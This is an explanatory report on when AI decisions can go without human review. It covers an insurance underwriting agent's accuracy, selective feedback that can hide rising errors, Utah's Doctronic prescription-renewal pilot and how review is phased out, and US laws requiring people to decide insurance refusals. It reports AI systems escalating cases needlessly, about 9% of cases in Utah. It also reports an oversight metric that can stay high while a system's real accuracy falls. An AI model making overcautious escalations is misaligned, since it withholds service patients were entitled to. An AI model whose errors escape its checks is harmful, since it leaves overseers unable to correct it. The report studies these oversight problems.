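| Meets every rule | 96.9% | 95.3% | 100.0% |
| Openly breaks one rule | 84.3% | 83.5% | 81.9% |
| Requires combining several facts | 70.1% | 66.1% | 78.0% |
| Lacks a fact that outside records contain | 80.3% | 85.8% | 88.2% |
| Lacks a fact that is not available anywhere | 56.7% | 53.5% | 84.3% |
| All applications | 77.6% | 76.9% | 86.5% |

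The biggest improvement was in recognising applications that lacked a fact needed for a sound decision. The single model accepted or rejected 55 of those 127 applications anyway, while the agentic system did so with 20. Searching the guidebook didn't help by itself, since a rule about floor space is of little use if the application doesn't give the floor space.

The procedure also mattered more than the model. With the much weaker GPT-4o mini, the agentic system was right 85.1% of the time, much more often than GPT-5.2 working alone. Part of the advantage came from outside records that the single model couldn't consult.

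The agentic system still got more than one decision in eight wrong, including 23 of the 127 applications that openly broke a rule. Some of those 23 errors may have been needless referrals, which are much less serious than wrongful approvals, but the published accuracy figures don't separate the two. A fixed rule could catch many of these rule-breaking applications if the form recorded the relevant fact in its own field. Real applications are messier than these synthetic ones, and Richardson and colleagues present the system as a way to sort underwriters' work, not to replace them.

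### Selective feedback

All the rates in this section come from cases where someone knew the right answer. Once a system decides most cases alone, people work out the right answer only for those it escalates. This is called selective feedback.

In the insurer's example, people see the 800 escalated cases, 320 of which the system got wrong. They don't see the other 9,200, which contain 80 errors. The two groups are so different that the error rate in one is almost useless for estimating the rate in the other. If a new policy form raised the number of errors in the unseen cases from 80 to 300, the escalated cases might look the same, and complaints would reveal only some of the new errors.

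Mazzoni and Failla built a system that starts by silently comparing its answers with people's decisions. When its recent agreement rate is high enough, it begins to challenge those decisions, and when the rate passes 80%, it takes over and consults people only if it lacks evidence. From then on, its decisions don't count towards the agreement rate unless somebody flags a mistake. The rate can therefore stay above 80% long after actual agreement has fallen below that level. The rate also measures agreement with people, who may be wrong.

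To keep the measurement current, the researchers gave the first 100 cases of each quarter to a simulated expert who was always right. They tested the system on 2,000 synthetic customer-support questions spread over a year, during which product updates changed some of the correct answers. When updates affected 40% of the questions in each later quarter, the system's final error rate was about 10%. A simpler version received the same expert answers but decided every other case except those where it lacked evidence, and its error rate was 14%. When updates affected only 10% of the questions, the more cautious system did no better than the simpler one.

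Even with the quarterly checks, errors were concentrated in questions whose answers had changed. In the 40% test, the cautious system got 23% to 27% of those questions wrong, compared with 3% to 5% of the others. An insurer would face the same risk each time it changed an endorsement, because its system would have many past decisions that followed the old wording.

The remedy is to keep sending people a random sample of the cases the system would have settled alone, and to have them decide each case before they see the system's answer. The sample should include extra cases affected by any recent rule change. The next section discusses how large the sample must be.

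## How much evidence justifies ending review: prescription renewals in Utah

Before a firm stops checking a system's decisions, it has to decide how many checked cases are enough. Utah and the company Doctronic have set a number in a contract. Doctronic's chatbot assesses residents' requests to renew their prescriptions, and the contract phases out doctors' review as the number of checked cases grows. The service went live in December 2025, according to Deseret News (2026), and the state announced it in January. Medical Economics (2026) reports that Utah officials describe it as the first state-approved programme in which an AI system can legally take part in medical decisions about renewals.

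### What the state waived

State and federal laws let only licensed professionals prescribe. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which legislators created in 2024, can temporarily set aside a state rule so that a company can test a product the rule would block. The regulator for the field has to agree, and for prescriptions that is the Division of Professional Licensing.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* was signed in October 2025, despite its title. For 12 months, it lets Doctronic's system authorise a pharmacist to renew a Utah resident's existing prescription. The licensing division promises not to treat this as unlicensed practice, or to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that the AI handled. Other laws still apply, patients can still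 sue, and the state or the company can end the arrangement at any time.

Doctronic argues for the waiver on the grounds that renewals take doctors' time but seldom need much thought. In its proposal, attached to the agreement, the company says that all but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care doctors in at least some areas, and that doctors often renew prescriptions without contact with the patient. A delayed renewal can leave someone without a drug they need.

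### How the system handles a renewal

The agreement sets out the steps:

1. The patient creates an account, proves their identity, and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or an old label.
2. Software matches the name and reads the drug and dose. It then looks the patient up in Surescripts, a national network of prescription records.
3. The chatbot asks why the patient takes the drug, whether it works, and whether they have had side effects. It also asks about allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and any blood tests that the drug requires.
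4. The system applies clinical guidelines, then either approves a supply for 30, 60 or 90 days or escalates the case to a doctor.

The AI can't start a new drug or change a dose. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports 192 eligible drugs, for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The list excludes controlled substances such as opioids.

One escalation trigger is a fixed rule like those in the previous section. If Surescripts shows a more recent prescription with a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a doctor. The other triggers depend more on the system's judgement. It must escalate when the information conflicts, when the patient may be having complications from the drug, or when the case is more complex than "predetermined safety thresholds" allow, which the agreement doesn't define.

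Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists know which renewals came from the AI and can refer a renewal to one of Doctronic's doctors. A second language model reviews the conversations for problems. But if the software can't read the label or match the name, it gives the patient an email address for technical support instead of passing the case to a doctor.

### Three phases

The signed agreement removes review as follows:

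| Phase | Cases | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 patients | Every decision, before the pharmacy receives the renewal |
| Two | Next 1,000 patients | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

Phase two still measures the system on every case, so it avoids selective feedback. But doctors can no longer prevent a mistake, only limit its effects. If the drug does harm gradually, a doctor who spots the mistake within days can phone the patient before much damage is done, but a few days may be too late if the patient should never have taken the drug again.

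Other accounts describe the phases differently, partly because the state has changed them. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the pilot was originally going to advance after 250 prescriptions in total. Now each group of medicines advances separately, once pharmacies have filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the office has approved the move. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as a check of 10% of cases. That conflicts with the agreement and with an April 2026 letter from the state, which says a clinician must review prescriptions soon after they are issued. The 10% figure probably belongs to phase three.

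About seven months into the pilot, Fierce Healthcare reported that it was still in phase one. The office's FAQ, which also covers pilots launched in October, mentions no move to phase two. The original 12 months ended in October, and the FAQ says any extension requires a decision by the office but doesn't record one. Phase one is therefore the last confirmed phase. Doctors were still checking every renewal in that phase, so the results below come from a system under full review.

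### The first five months

In May the state published results from the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Doctronic's own doctors reviewed both groups.

The first doctor agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as laboratory results, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. A second doctor then reviewed those cases. In 97% of all recommended renewals, at least one of the two doctors found renewal appropriate based on the information the AI had gathered.

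The 97% figure makes the system look better than it should, because a second doctor saw a case only if the first had not approved it. The second opinion could therefore raise the agreement rate but never lower it. Both doctors withheld approval in 3% of cases, and the second overruled the first in another 6%. If second doctors had also read the renewals that the first approved, and had been just as strict overall, they would have objected to a further 6%. The agreement rate would then be 85% if both doctors had to approve, compared with 91% if only the first doctor's decision counted and 97% if one approval was enough.

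Doctors judged 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31%, or about 9% of all cases, overly cautious. Together with the renewals that at least one doctor approved, the overly cautious escalations imply a false-escalation rate of about 11%. *Doc in a Box* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, calls the results "very reasonable" and quotes the state's view that too much caution is welcome in a new system.

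Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That would reduce needless escalations, but the 91% result applies only to the system before tuning. Doctors would have to check the tuned system again, especially on borderline cases that the earlier version escalated. Michelle Mello of Stanford, in a commentary summarised by TechTarget, warned that companies may be able to change an AI tool significantly after its adoption without the scrutiny it first received.

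### The October figures

Doctronic reported to the state that patients made 2,317 requests from January to September and that the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. Thirteen of the renewals that doctors reviewed raised safety concerns on which both doctors disagreed with the AI. The public radio station KUER and the Utah Investigative Journalism Project published these figures in October, and Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) summarises them.

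The AI therefore completed at most 26% of requests, although in the May results it recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The two percentages must have different denominators. The system may turn many people away before assessing them, for example because their drug isn't on the list or the software can't read the label. If so, the 72% covers only the requests it assessed.

Nonalgorithmic does not give the number of renewals reviewed, so the 13 cases can't be turned into an error rate. If doctors reviewed 600, the rate would be 2.2%, though the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 4% because of chance. If they had reviewed all 2,317 requests, it would be 0.6%. In the May results, both doctors withheld approval in 3% of recommended renewals. At that rate, 13 cases would imply about 430 reviewed renewals, which is consistent with the total of fewer than 600. This is only a guess, because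 a request for more information is not necessarily a safety concern.

Doctronic has also said that the pilot has had no adverse events. As long as doctors check every renewal before release, a lack of adverse events is evidence about the AI and the doctors together. The 13 flagged renewals may have caused no harm because doctors saw them first. The state had begun its own review of Doctronic's figures by November, using ten volunteer clinicians.

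### What a clean record proves

Even a perfect record in phase one would leave a lot of uncertainty. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent cases is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If the true error rate is 1.2%, the chance of seeing no errors in 250 cases is about 5%. Seeing none therefore rules out error rates above about 1.2% with 95% confidence, but not lower rates. Dividing three by the number of error-free cases gives the approximate limit for other sample sizes.

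| Cases checked, with no errors | Highest error rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

An error rate of 1.2% would mean 1,200 wrong renewals among 100,000. If phase two also found no errors, the plausible maximum would fall to about 240. "No adverse events" in fewer than 600 renewals would be compatible with a rate of one in 200, even if patients had reported every event.

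The calculation assumes the cases are independent, but in Utah they may not be. The agreement counted patients, but the FAQ counts prescriptions. Doctronic's other co-founder, Matt Pavelle, told Fierce Healthcare that many people return almost immediately to renew a second drug, and sometimes a third. If a patient forgets to mention kidney disease, all those renewals may be wrong for the same reason. In the worst case, 250 prescriptions from 125 people would provide only as much evidence as 125 independent cases, and an error rate of up to 2.4% would be plausible even if reviewers found no errors.

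The early users may also differ from later ones. The office acknowledges that it doesn't know what kind of patient chooses the service. If the first 250 are mostly healthy people with one simple prescription, the results provide little evidence about older patients who take eight drugs.

Counting each medicine group separately is an improvement, because a good average can hide a dangerous group. It also requires many more cases. The drug list attached to the agreement uses at least nine classes, such as cardiovascular drugs and mental health drugs. If those are the groups, phase one now requires at least 2,250 prescriptions instead of 250. At the pace of the first nine months, that would take almost three years. If the AI had completed fewer than 600 renewals in total by the end of September, no more than two groups could have reached 250.

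Even a group of drugs can be too broad for 250 cases to test every drug in it. The cardiovascular class originally included flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, alongside common blood pressure pills. If 2% of the group's prescriptions had been for flecainide, 250 cases would have included about five of them. The state has since removed flecainide from the list, which was better than waiting for enough cases to test it.

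A different problem in phase three is that a small sample might not reveal that the system had got worse. If Doctronic renewed 1,000 prescriptions a month, doctors checked 5% of them, and 1% of renewals were wrong, a monthly sample of 50 would contain no errors about 60% of the time. Doctors would need six months of samples to have a 95% chance of seeing even one error, and by then the system would have made about 60 wrong renewals.

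The number of cases sampled matters much more here than the percentage. At the pilot's 2026 volume of fewer than 70 completed renewals a month, a 10% check would cover six or seven files. A contract that required at least 300 checks a month would give much better protection, though a small service would then have to check every renewal.

### Pass marks

The Doctronic agreement lists the measures used to decide whether the pilot can advance, including how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no minimum score for any of them. Readers of the May results therefore can't tell whether 91% was a passing score.

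A later pilot, of Legion Health's system for renewing psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants, does have pass marks. The Utah Department of Commerce says doctors must agree with the system on more than 98% of the first 250 requests, which they review before the prescription is renewed, and on more than 99% of the next 1,000, which they review afterwards. Neither 91% nor 97% would meet the first mark.

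A system whose long-run agreement rate is below the pass mark can still pass by luck. The first test requires more than 98% agreement on 250 requests, which allows up to four disagreements. A system that doctors would disagree with 3% of the time in the long run would have about a 13% chance of passing, and one with a 1% disagreement rate would have about an 11% chance of failing. The second test is harder to pass by luck because 1,000 cases give a more precise result, but by then the doctors are reviewing renewals that have already gone to the pharmacy.

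### Why agreement is not accuracy

All these calculations treat a doctor's disagreement as an error by the machine. In practice, doctors miss real errors and object to sound decisions, as the trials in the third section showed. Two invented sets of 1,000 renewals show how misleading the agreement rate can be:

| | Unsafe renewals | Doctors object to | Agreement | Actually safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
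| System A | 50 | 8 unsafe and 1 safe | 99.1% | 95% |
| System B | 10 | 10 unsafe and 80 safe | 91% | 99% |

System A would pass Legion's tests and system B would fail them, although B is five times safer. Doctronic's 91% is therefore consistent with excellent performance, but also with poor performance if the doctors missed many errors.

The state looks beyond the raw percentages. When the AI and a doctor disagree, Doctronic uses a published scale to rate how serious the consequences could have been. In an update about three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* says that all the reported cases ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". These ratings help separate dangerous renewals from differences of opinion, but they cover only errors that a doctor noticed, and the company rated its own cases.

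Doctors could instead decide some requests using the patient's full medical record, without seeing the AI's recommendation. Researchers could also check whether patients with AI renewals later needed hospital care more often than similar patients with ordinary renewals. That would measure what the public cares about, but it would take longer and require far more patients, because serious harm from a routine renewal is rare. According to the three-month update, the office had no robust evidence of benefits either, because most of those measurements were due in later phases.

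### What the system can't see

Agreement is least informative when the doctor and the machine are missing the same fact. In an invented example, a patient has taken metformin for diabetes for years. Last week a blood test at her clinic showed that her kidneys were failing, but nobody has told her yet. Surescripts shows regular refills, and she tells the chatbot that she feels well. The system wrongly approves the renewal, and a doctor who reads only what the chatbot collected does too, so the case counts as an agreement.

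Four researchers made this objection in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in August 2026. Nonalgorithmic quotes their central point: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." They noted that the public materials did not show that the system could read laboratory results or doctors' notes. In the May results, some reviewers withheld approval because they wanted laboratory results, which suggests the same weakness.

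In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) had raised a broader objection. In a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, it wrote that every refill needs a new clinical assessment, and that patients who go without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The board complained that it had learned of the pilot only after the system went live, and recommended suspending the pilot immediately. Its chair, Alan Smith, speaking for himself, told the Associated Press that patients' circumstances have often changed when he sees them after six months.

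The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that several medical professionals had vetted the pilot before launch and that a licensed doctor still reviewed every refill. They invited the board to examine the data with them. In July, Perrone's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the five people overseeing the programme were AI specialists and none was a doctor. The office has since formed a working group with the medical board.

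The state's answer was a good reason not to suspend phase one, but it didn't settle the board's main concern about what happens once doctors no longer review every refill. Agreement between the doctors and the system in phase one can't settle it either if the doctors rely on the same incomplete information as the system.

The office took up that problem two weeks later. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists what a clinic's full record may contain that Surescripts doesn't, including kidney tests, blood pressure trends, new diagnoses, and notes from a hospital that stopped a drug. It concedes that long-term illness, the pilot's main subject, is where this history matters most. It then considers three options:

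- **Require the record.** Doctronic could renew a drug only if it obtained the patient's record or the patient accepted a free video appointment.
- **Encourage it.** Doctronic would recommend one or the other, and record the reason if the patient refused both.
- **Change nothing.**

The office chose the second option. Its best argument is that ordinary renewals often rest on limited information too. A doctor covering for a colleague may approve a queue of requests without looking closely at recent tests, and a Utah pharmacist can supply an emergency refill without a doctor's approval. A strict requirement would also exclude many of the people the pilot is supposed to help. The memo cites an estimate that 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider.

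This argument supports some AI renewals, but not the claim that the missing records matter little. The memo says the drug list already excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet it also proposes requiring current laboratory results before the system renews certain blood thinners, and a blood test within 30 days of the first refill of the diuretic chlorthalidone. The original list included all of these drugs, as well as levothyroxine, a thyroid drug that also needs blood tests for safe use, according to Nonalgorithmic.

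The proposed requirements are the more convincing part of the memo. For blood thinners, the system would have to ask about bleeding, signs of a stroke, new painkillers and planned surgery, and escalate if the patient answered yes to any of these. A doctor would also have to see the patient after about 90 days. These rules force the system to get the facts it needs for a safe decision. Ten thousand more cases in which doctors and an AI agreed would not provide those facts if both lacked them.

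### How much evidence is enough

There is no single number of cases at which it becomes safe to stop reviewing, because the answer depends on how bad the errors are. Let *p* be the error rate, *d* the doctors' detection rate, *H* the average harm from an error in dollars, and *c* the cost of one review. Review is worth its cost when

*p* × *d* × *H* > *c*.

Suppose a review costs $5 and catches 60% of errors. After 250 cases without an error, the error rate *p* could still be 1.2%. On that cautious assumption, the firm should continue reviewing if the average error does more than about $700 of harm. After 1,000 cases without an error, the threshold rises to about $2,800.

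That might be enough evidence for an allergy pill. But a wrong renewal of a blood thinner can lead to a haemorrhage, and might do $50,000 of harm on average. The firm would then need to show an error rate below about 0.017%, which takes roughly 18,000 clean cases, so a single rule of 250 cases per group can't be right for both drugs.

If waiting for a doctor costs the average patient $10 in missed doses and inconvenience, the total cost of each $5 review is $15 and the thresholds triple, so the state's argument about access matters. A firm's saving is a poor guide to the public interest because it leaves out the effects on patients. Doctronic charges $4 for a renewal, so it would lose money on every one if a doctor's review cost $5, however much harm those reviews prevented.

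### From renewals to new prescriptions

In October 2026 Utah went beyond renewals and authorised Nolla Health's AI to diagnose mild acne and prescribe for it. KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) describes this as the first state-regulated path for an AI system to issue initial prescriptions. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) covers it alongside the refill pilots of Doctronic, Legion and August AI. The state also brought in outside evaluators, according to *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026).

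Writing a new prescription takes more than renewing one, because no doctor has already examined the patient and chosen the drug. The state compensates by limiting the possible harm. Nolla's system can prescribe only certain creams and other treatments applied to the skin, under the rules in the office's FAQ. "Hard stops" make it block or escalate any case in which the patient is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne.

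Review ends in stages here too, but some conditions are stricter than Doctronic's. At first, two independent doctors must approve every prescription. To advance to weekly reviews after the fact, the system needs at least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops across "hundreds of cases". In the last stage, doctors check at least 10% of cases a month, along with every reported adverse event. A severe adverse event or critical failure returns the whole system to full review.

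A 95% threshold, lower than Legion's, is defensible if doctors often disagree about which acne cream to try first and the wrong one does little harm. It also makes sense to separate those disagreements from missed hard stops, which are more serious.

But "no missed hard stops" may be weaker evidence than it sounds, because its strength depends on how many patients had a condition that should have stopped the system. If only 30 of 300 did, the system could have caught all 30 and still have a true miss rate of almost 10%. Instead of waiting for enough pregnant patients to request acne cream, evaluators could learn far more by testing the system on hundreds of simulated patients who mention a pregnancy late in the conversation or describe it indirectly.

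### The federal regulator

Utah can waive only its own rules. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software that diagnoses disease or guides treatment. Doctronic's executives regard their AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that some experts think the AI falls under the FDA's authority, and that the executives wouldn't say whether they had sought the agency's permission. The agreement leaves the company responsible for obtaining any federal approval it needs.

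The FDA has so far left the matter to Utah. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, an article by the law firm Dinsmore, notes that the agency has previously deferred to states whose laws authorise the conduct. In July, the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the FDA had signalled it did not plan to intervene. Leaving the matter to Utah is an enforcement decision and does not show whether the system is safe.

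The FDA took a different route in 2018 when it authorised IDx-DR, a system that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and decides, without a specialist, whether to refer the patient. The manufacturer had first tested it on 900 patients at ten primary care sites. It detected about 87% of those who had the disease and correctly cleared about 90% of those who didn't.

The eye trial set its minimum scores in advance and tested the system before clinics could rely on it. It also avoided the main weakness of Utah's agreement rates, because experts at a separate reading centre determined who had the disease using more detailed images than the system received. They could therefore find errors that the system's photographs would not reveal. A comparable test of prescription renewals would give the reviewing doctors each patient's full record, including the blood tests that the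 chatbot doesn't have access to.

IDx-DR missed about one case in eight, so the precedent doesn't show that a medical AI must be nearly perfect. That error rate may be acceptable when many patients would otherwise get no eye examination. A single trial would be harder to run for Doctronic, because its renewal system covers about 190 drugs, each with its own dangers, while IDx-DR checks for one disease.

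### A licence for medical AI

Some doctors would prefer to license such systems much as states license people. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania told Perrone that Utah has in effect given a medical licence to something that isn't human. *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (Bressman, 2026) calls the state's approach a "flawed regulatory playbook". TechTarget reports that he wants a common set of standards that a clinical AI must meet before it can practise. Such a licence would replace separate agreements with each company. Doctronic and Legion would have to reach the same pass marks for the same drugs, and a system approved in Utah wouldn't need new tests in Arizona.

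John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that clinical decisions without appropriate physician oversight always put patients at risk. If "appropriate" means that a doctor must see each case, no amount of evidence could justify phase three. But a doctor who approves renewals from a queue without reading them also puts patients at risk, so the useful comparison is between the AI and the review that patients actually get.

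Examiners can assume that a doctor who passes in June will be much the same in July, but they can't assume this of an AI, because a company can replace the model behind its chatbot overnight. The new version may make different mistakes even if it is better on average. A licence for AI would therefore have to apply to a particular version, list of drugs and set of information sources. Any significant change should return the system to full review until doctors have checked enough new cases.

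## Refusals and approvals in insurance

Doctronic's system in Utah can renew a prescription or send the case to a doctor, but it can't turn the patient down. Many American insurance laws similarly allow a machine to approve a claim or a treatment by itself, but require a person to make any decision to refuse one.

A refusal is the plainest kind of adverse decision. A home insurer can refuse to pay for a loss. A health insurer can refuse to cover treatment before it starts, during a stay in a hospital or nursing home, or when the bill arrives. Most of the health insurance laws described here apply when the insurer says a treatment isn't medically necessary, meaning this particular patient doesn't need it.

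### Why refusals get a person

Insurers choose the AI systems that decide their customers' claims. If a system pays a claim it should have refused, the insurer loses money and has a strong reason to find the fault. But wrongly refusing a claim saves the insurer money at the customer's expense, and the insurer may never hear about the mistake. An insurer that follows its own interests will therefore fix wrongful payments before wrongful refusals.

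Appeals correct only part of this imbalance. In Medicare Advantage, the government pays private insurers to cover older and disabled Americans. These insurers refused 3.2 million requests for prior authorisation in 2023, according to the industry critic Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*. Patients appealed about 12% of the refusals and won more than 80% of those appeals, which reversed more than 300,000 refusals, or roughly a tenth of the total. Patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, and some probably won by sending documents the insurer hadn't seen, so the 80% is not an error rate. But nobody knows how many of the unchallenged refusals were wrong.

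The rule also takes little of doctors' time, because insurers approve most requests. Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* (2026) reports that Medicare Advantage plans approved more than 93% of requests from 2019 to 2023. If a machine approved 930 of every 1,000 requests without a doctor, doctors would have 70 left to decide. At 15 minutes each, those would take 17.5 hours, compared with 250 hours for all 1,000, and most patients wouldn't have to wait for a doctor's decision.

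Insurers describe their own practice in much the same way. Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026) cites a survey by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state insurance regulators coordinate. Among companies selling individual major medical policies, 68% were using or exploring AI to approve prior authorisations, but only 12% were using or exploring it to refuse them. Cigna's chief executive, David Cordani, has said that AI is "never used for a denial", according to KFF Health News.

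Even if that is accurate, the machine can influence refusals. If it approves every request it can and sends the rest to a doctor, the doctor knows that each file in the queue has failed the machine's test. Automation bias could then lead the doctor to look for reasons to refuse. An insurer could reduce this effect by mixing in some files that the machine would have approved, without marking them.

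### Where the distinction breaks down

Wrong approvals cost money too, and the insurer doesn't always pay for them. Many large American employers pay their workers' medical claims themselves and hire an insurer only to process them. *Kraft Heinz, Ralph Lauren among large employers suing UnitedHealth* (Emerson, 2026) reports that six employers with such plans are suing the insurer, alleging that it improperly approved claims and charged undisclosed fees. Whether or not they win, an insurer has less reason to catch its own overpayments when it is spending someone else's money.

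An approval can also harm the patient if it is for a needless operation. And people may learn which claims a machine will approve. If a home insurer automatically pays every claim below $1,000, it should expect an unusual number of claims just under that amount.

These are reasons to check some approvals, particularly large ones. In the earlier example, a review costs $5 and reviewers catch 60% of errors. If 2% of payments are too high, each review saves an average of $3 when the average overpayment is $250, which is less than the review costs, but $120 when it is $10,000. It therefore makes sense to limit how much a machine can pay without human review, even where the law sets no limit.

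Delay is a harder problem. While a request waits for a doctor, the patient goes without the treatment even though the insurer hasn't refused it. Some laws therefore restrict AI's power to delay care as well as to deny it. But requiring a person to decide every refusal can itself cause delay. A quick refusal may even be better for the patient than a slow one, because the patient can appeal or choose another treatment sooner.

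Many decisions are partly approvals and partly refusals. If the insurer pays $4,000 of the $8,400 it owes for the burst pipe, it has refused more than half the claim, though its records may show the claim as paid. A health insurer can approve 17 days in a nursing home and refuse to pay for any more. It can also "downcode" a doctor's bill, paying for a cheaper service than the one billed.

A request for documents can have the same effect. If the system requests a second plumber's report, then photographs, then receipts, some homeowners will give up, and the insurer's statistics will show no refusal. The safest definition would count anything less than full payment by a fixed deadline as a refusal, and would not extend the deadline while the insurer waits for documents it didn't need.

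Some refusals, however, require no judgment. If a homeowner with a $1,000 deductible claims for $600 of damage, a program can check that the damage is below the deductible. Requiring an adjuster to sign that refusal only adds cost, unless the homeowner disputes the estimate.

### Medicare Advantage and state health insurance laws

Since January 2024, federal rules have let Medicare Advantage plans use AI in coverage decisions on two conditions. Plans must base decisions about medical necessity on "the circumstances of each specific individual", and a doctor or another health professional with relevant expertise must review any refusal based on medical necessity. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, proposed further safeguards on AI in November 2024. It left them out of the final rule in April 2025, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department.

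A plan can meet one of the two conditions without meeting the other. A plan that applied the same 17-day limit to everyone with a broken leg would violate the requirement to consider individual circumstances, even if a doctor signed every refusal letter. A plan that used a language model to read each patient's whole file might meet that requirement, but it would still need a professional to review any refusal.

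California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers from using AI alone to "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed doctor or other licensed health professional who is competent in the specific clinical issue may make the final decision on medical necessity. Read literally, this requirement covers approvals too, although the ban on AI acting alone mentions only decisions against the patient. The Act also requires insurers to review their AI tools' accuracy periodically and to open the tools to state inspection.

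Other states have followed. The information on laws in the table comes from summaries by the Kansas Legislative Research Department and Becker's Payer Issues (*7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026*, 2026), with detail on Washington from PYMNTS (*States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions*).

| State | Status in December 2026 | What a person must do before a refusal |
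|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Passed in 2025 | A health care provider reviews the request independently |
| Nebraska | Passed in 2025 | Contribute something, since AI can't be the sole basis |
| Washington | In force since 11 June | A licensed professional weighs the patient's history, circumstances and doctor's advice |
| Iowa | In force since 1 July | Contribute something, though AI may do the initial review |
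| Alabama | In force since 1 October | Contribute something, since AI can't decide alone |
| Colorado | From 1 January 2027 | A qualified professional reviews the AI's output |
| Georgia | From 1 January 2027 | Contribute something, since AI can't be the sole basis |
| Utah | From 1 January 2027 | The reviewer uses independent medical judgement |

A glance from a doctor may satisfy the laws that only forbid relying "solely" on AI. Arizona and Utah require the reviewer to judge independently, so the reviewer can't simply adopt the AI's reasons. According to Becker's Payer Issues, the Alabama and Georgia laws apply to coverage decisions in general. If courts apply them that broadly, insurers in those states couldn't let AI approve treatment on its own either.

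Lawyers and officials disagree about what Texas's 2025 law requires. The Kansas Legislative Research Department describes it as a ban on using AI to refuse treatment as medically unnecessary, with AI allowed only for administrative support and fraud detection. The National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* describes it as a ban on using AI this way without human oversight. Using AI to draft a refusal for a doctor to approve would be legal on the second reading and probably illegal on the first.

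A few states limit the use of AI to reduce payments. Since July 2026, Indiana has barred insurers from downcoding a claim based on AI alone, without a health professional's review, according to RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws*. From January 2028, Illinois will let automated tools flag a bill but require a person to make or review every reduction.

### Refusals the health laws miss

The biggest gap in the state laws concerns refusals based on the terms of the policy. Most of the laws cover decisions about medical necessity and may leave out these refusals, as KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) points out. For example, a language model might class the repair of a scar as cosmetic under a plan that excludes cosmetic surgery. That decision can take as much judgement as deciding whether the repair is medically necessary, but in many states no law specific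 to AI would require a person to check it.

State law also doesn't protect most workers with insurance through their employer, because their employers pay the claims themselves and a federal law, the Employee Retirement Income Security Act, generally exempts such plans from state insurance rules. The act requires a "full and fair" review of claims, but as of May 2026 no federal guidance explained what that means when AI does the reviewing. In one case KFF describes, the Department of Labor accused a large claims administrator of automatically refusing claims in bulk, without judging medical necessity for each patient, though the allegations didn't necessarily involve AI. The settlement created a fund to compensate patients.

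The state laws may not last. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The administration has since asked Congress to override those it considers cumbersome, though it wants states to keep general powers to prevent fraud and protect consumers. In May, KFF considered it an open question whether rules on insurers' use of AI would survive.

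### Home, car and flood insurance

These laws cover health insurance, so they do little for the homeowner with the burst pipe. New Jersey bill A5494 would bar insurers from using AI to make the final decision to refuse a home, car or flood claim, with penalties of up to $5,000 per violation, according to Santiago (2026), in *New Jersey bill targets AI-powered insurance claim denials*. On 20 November, Brodner (2026), in *NJ lawmakers weigh new limits on AI use in business decisions*, reported that the state's lawmakers were still considering four bills on AI in employment, housing and insurance.

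A ban on AI making the "final" decision would still let an adjuster sign refusals without reading the files. The older duty to investigate claims might help the homeowner more. Most states have adopted some version of the NAIC's model law on claims. The law firm McGuireWoods explains that the model law classes it as unfair to refuse to pay without "a reasonable investigation based upon all available information". If the insurer's own database held an endorsement that covered the loss and the system never retrieved it, the insurer would struggle to argue that it had used all available information. The duty applies whether a person or a machine refused the claim. It also avoids the question of how long an adjuster must look at a file, because it concerns the investigation as a whole.

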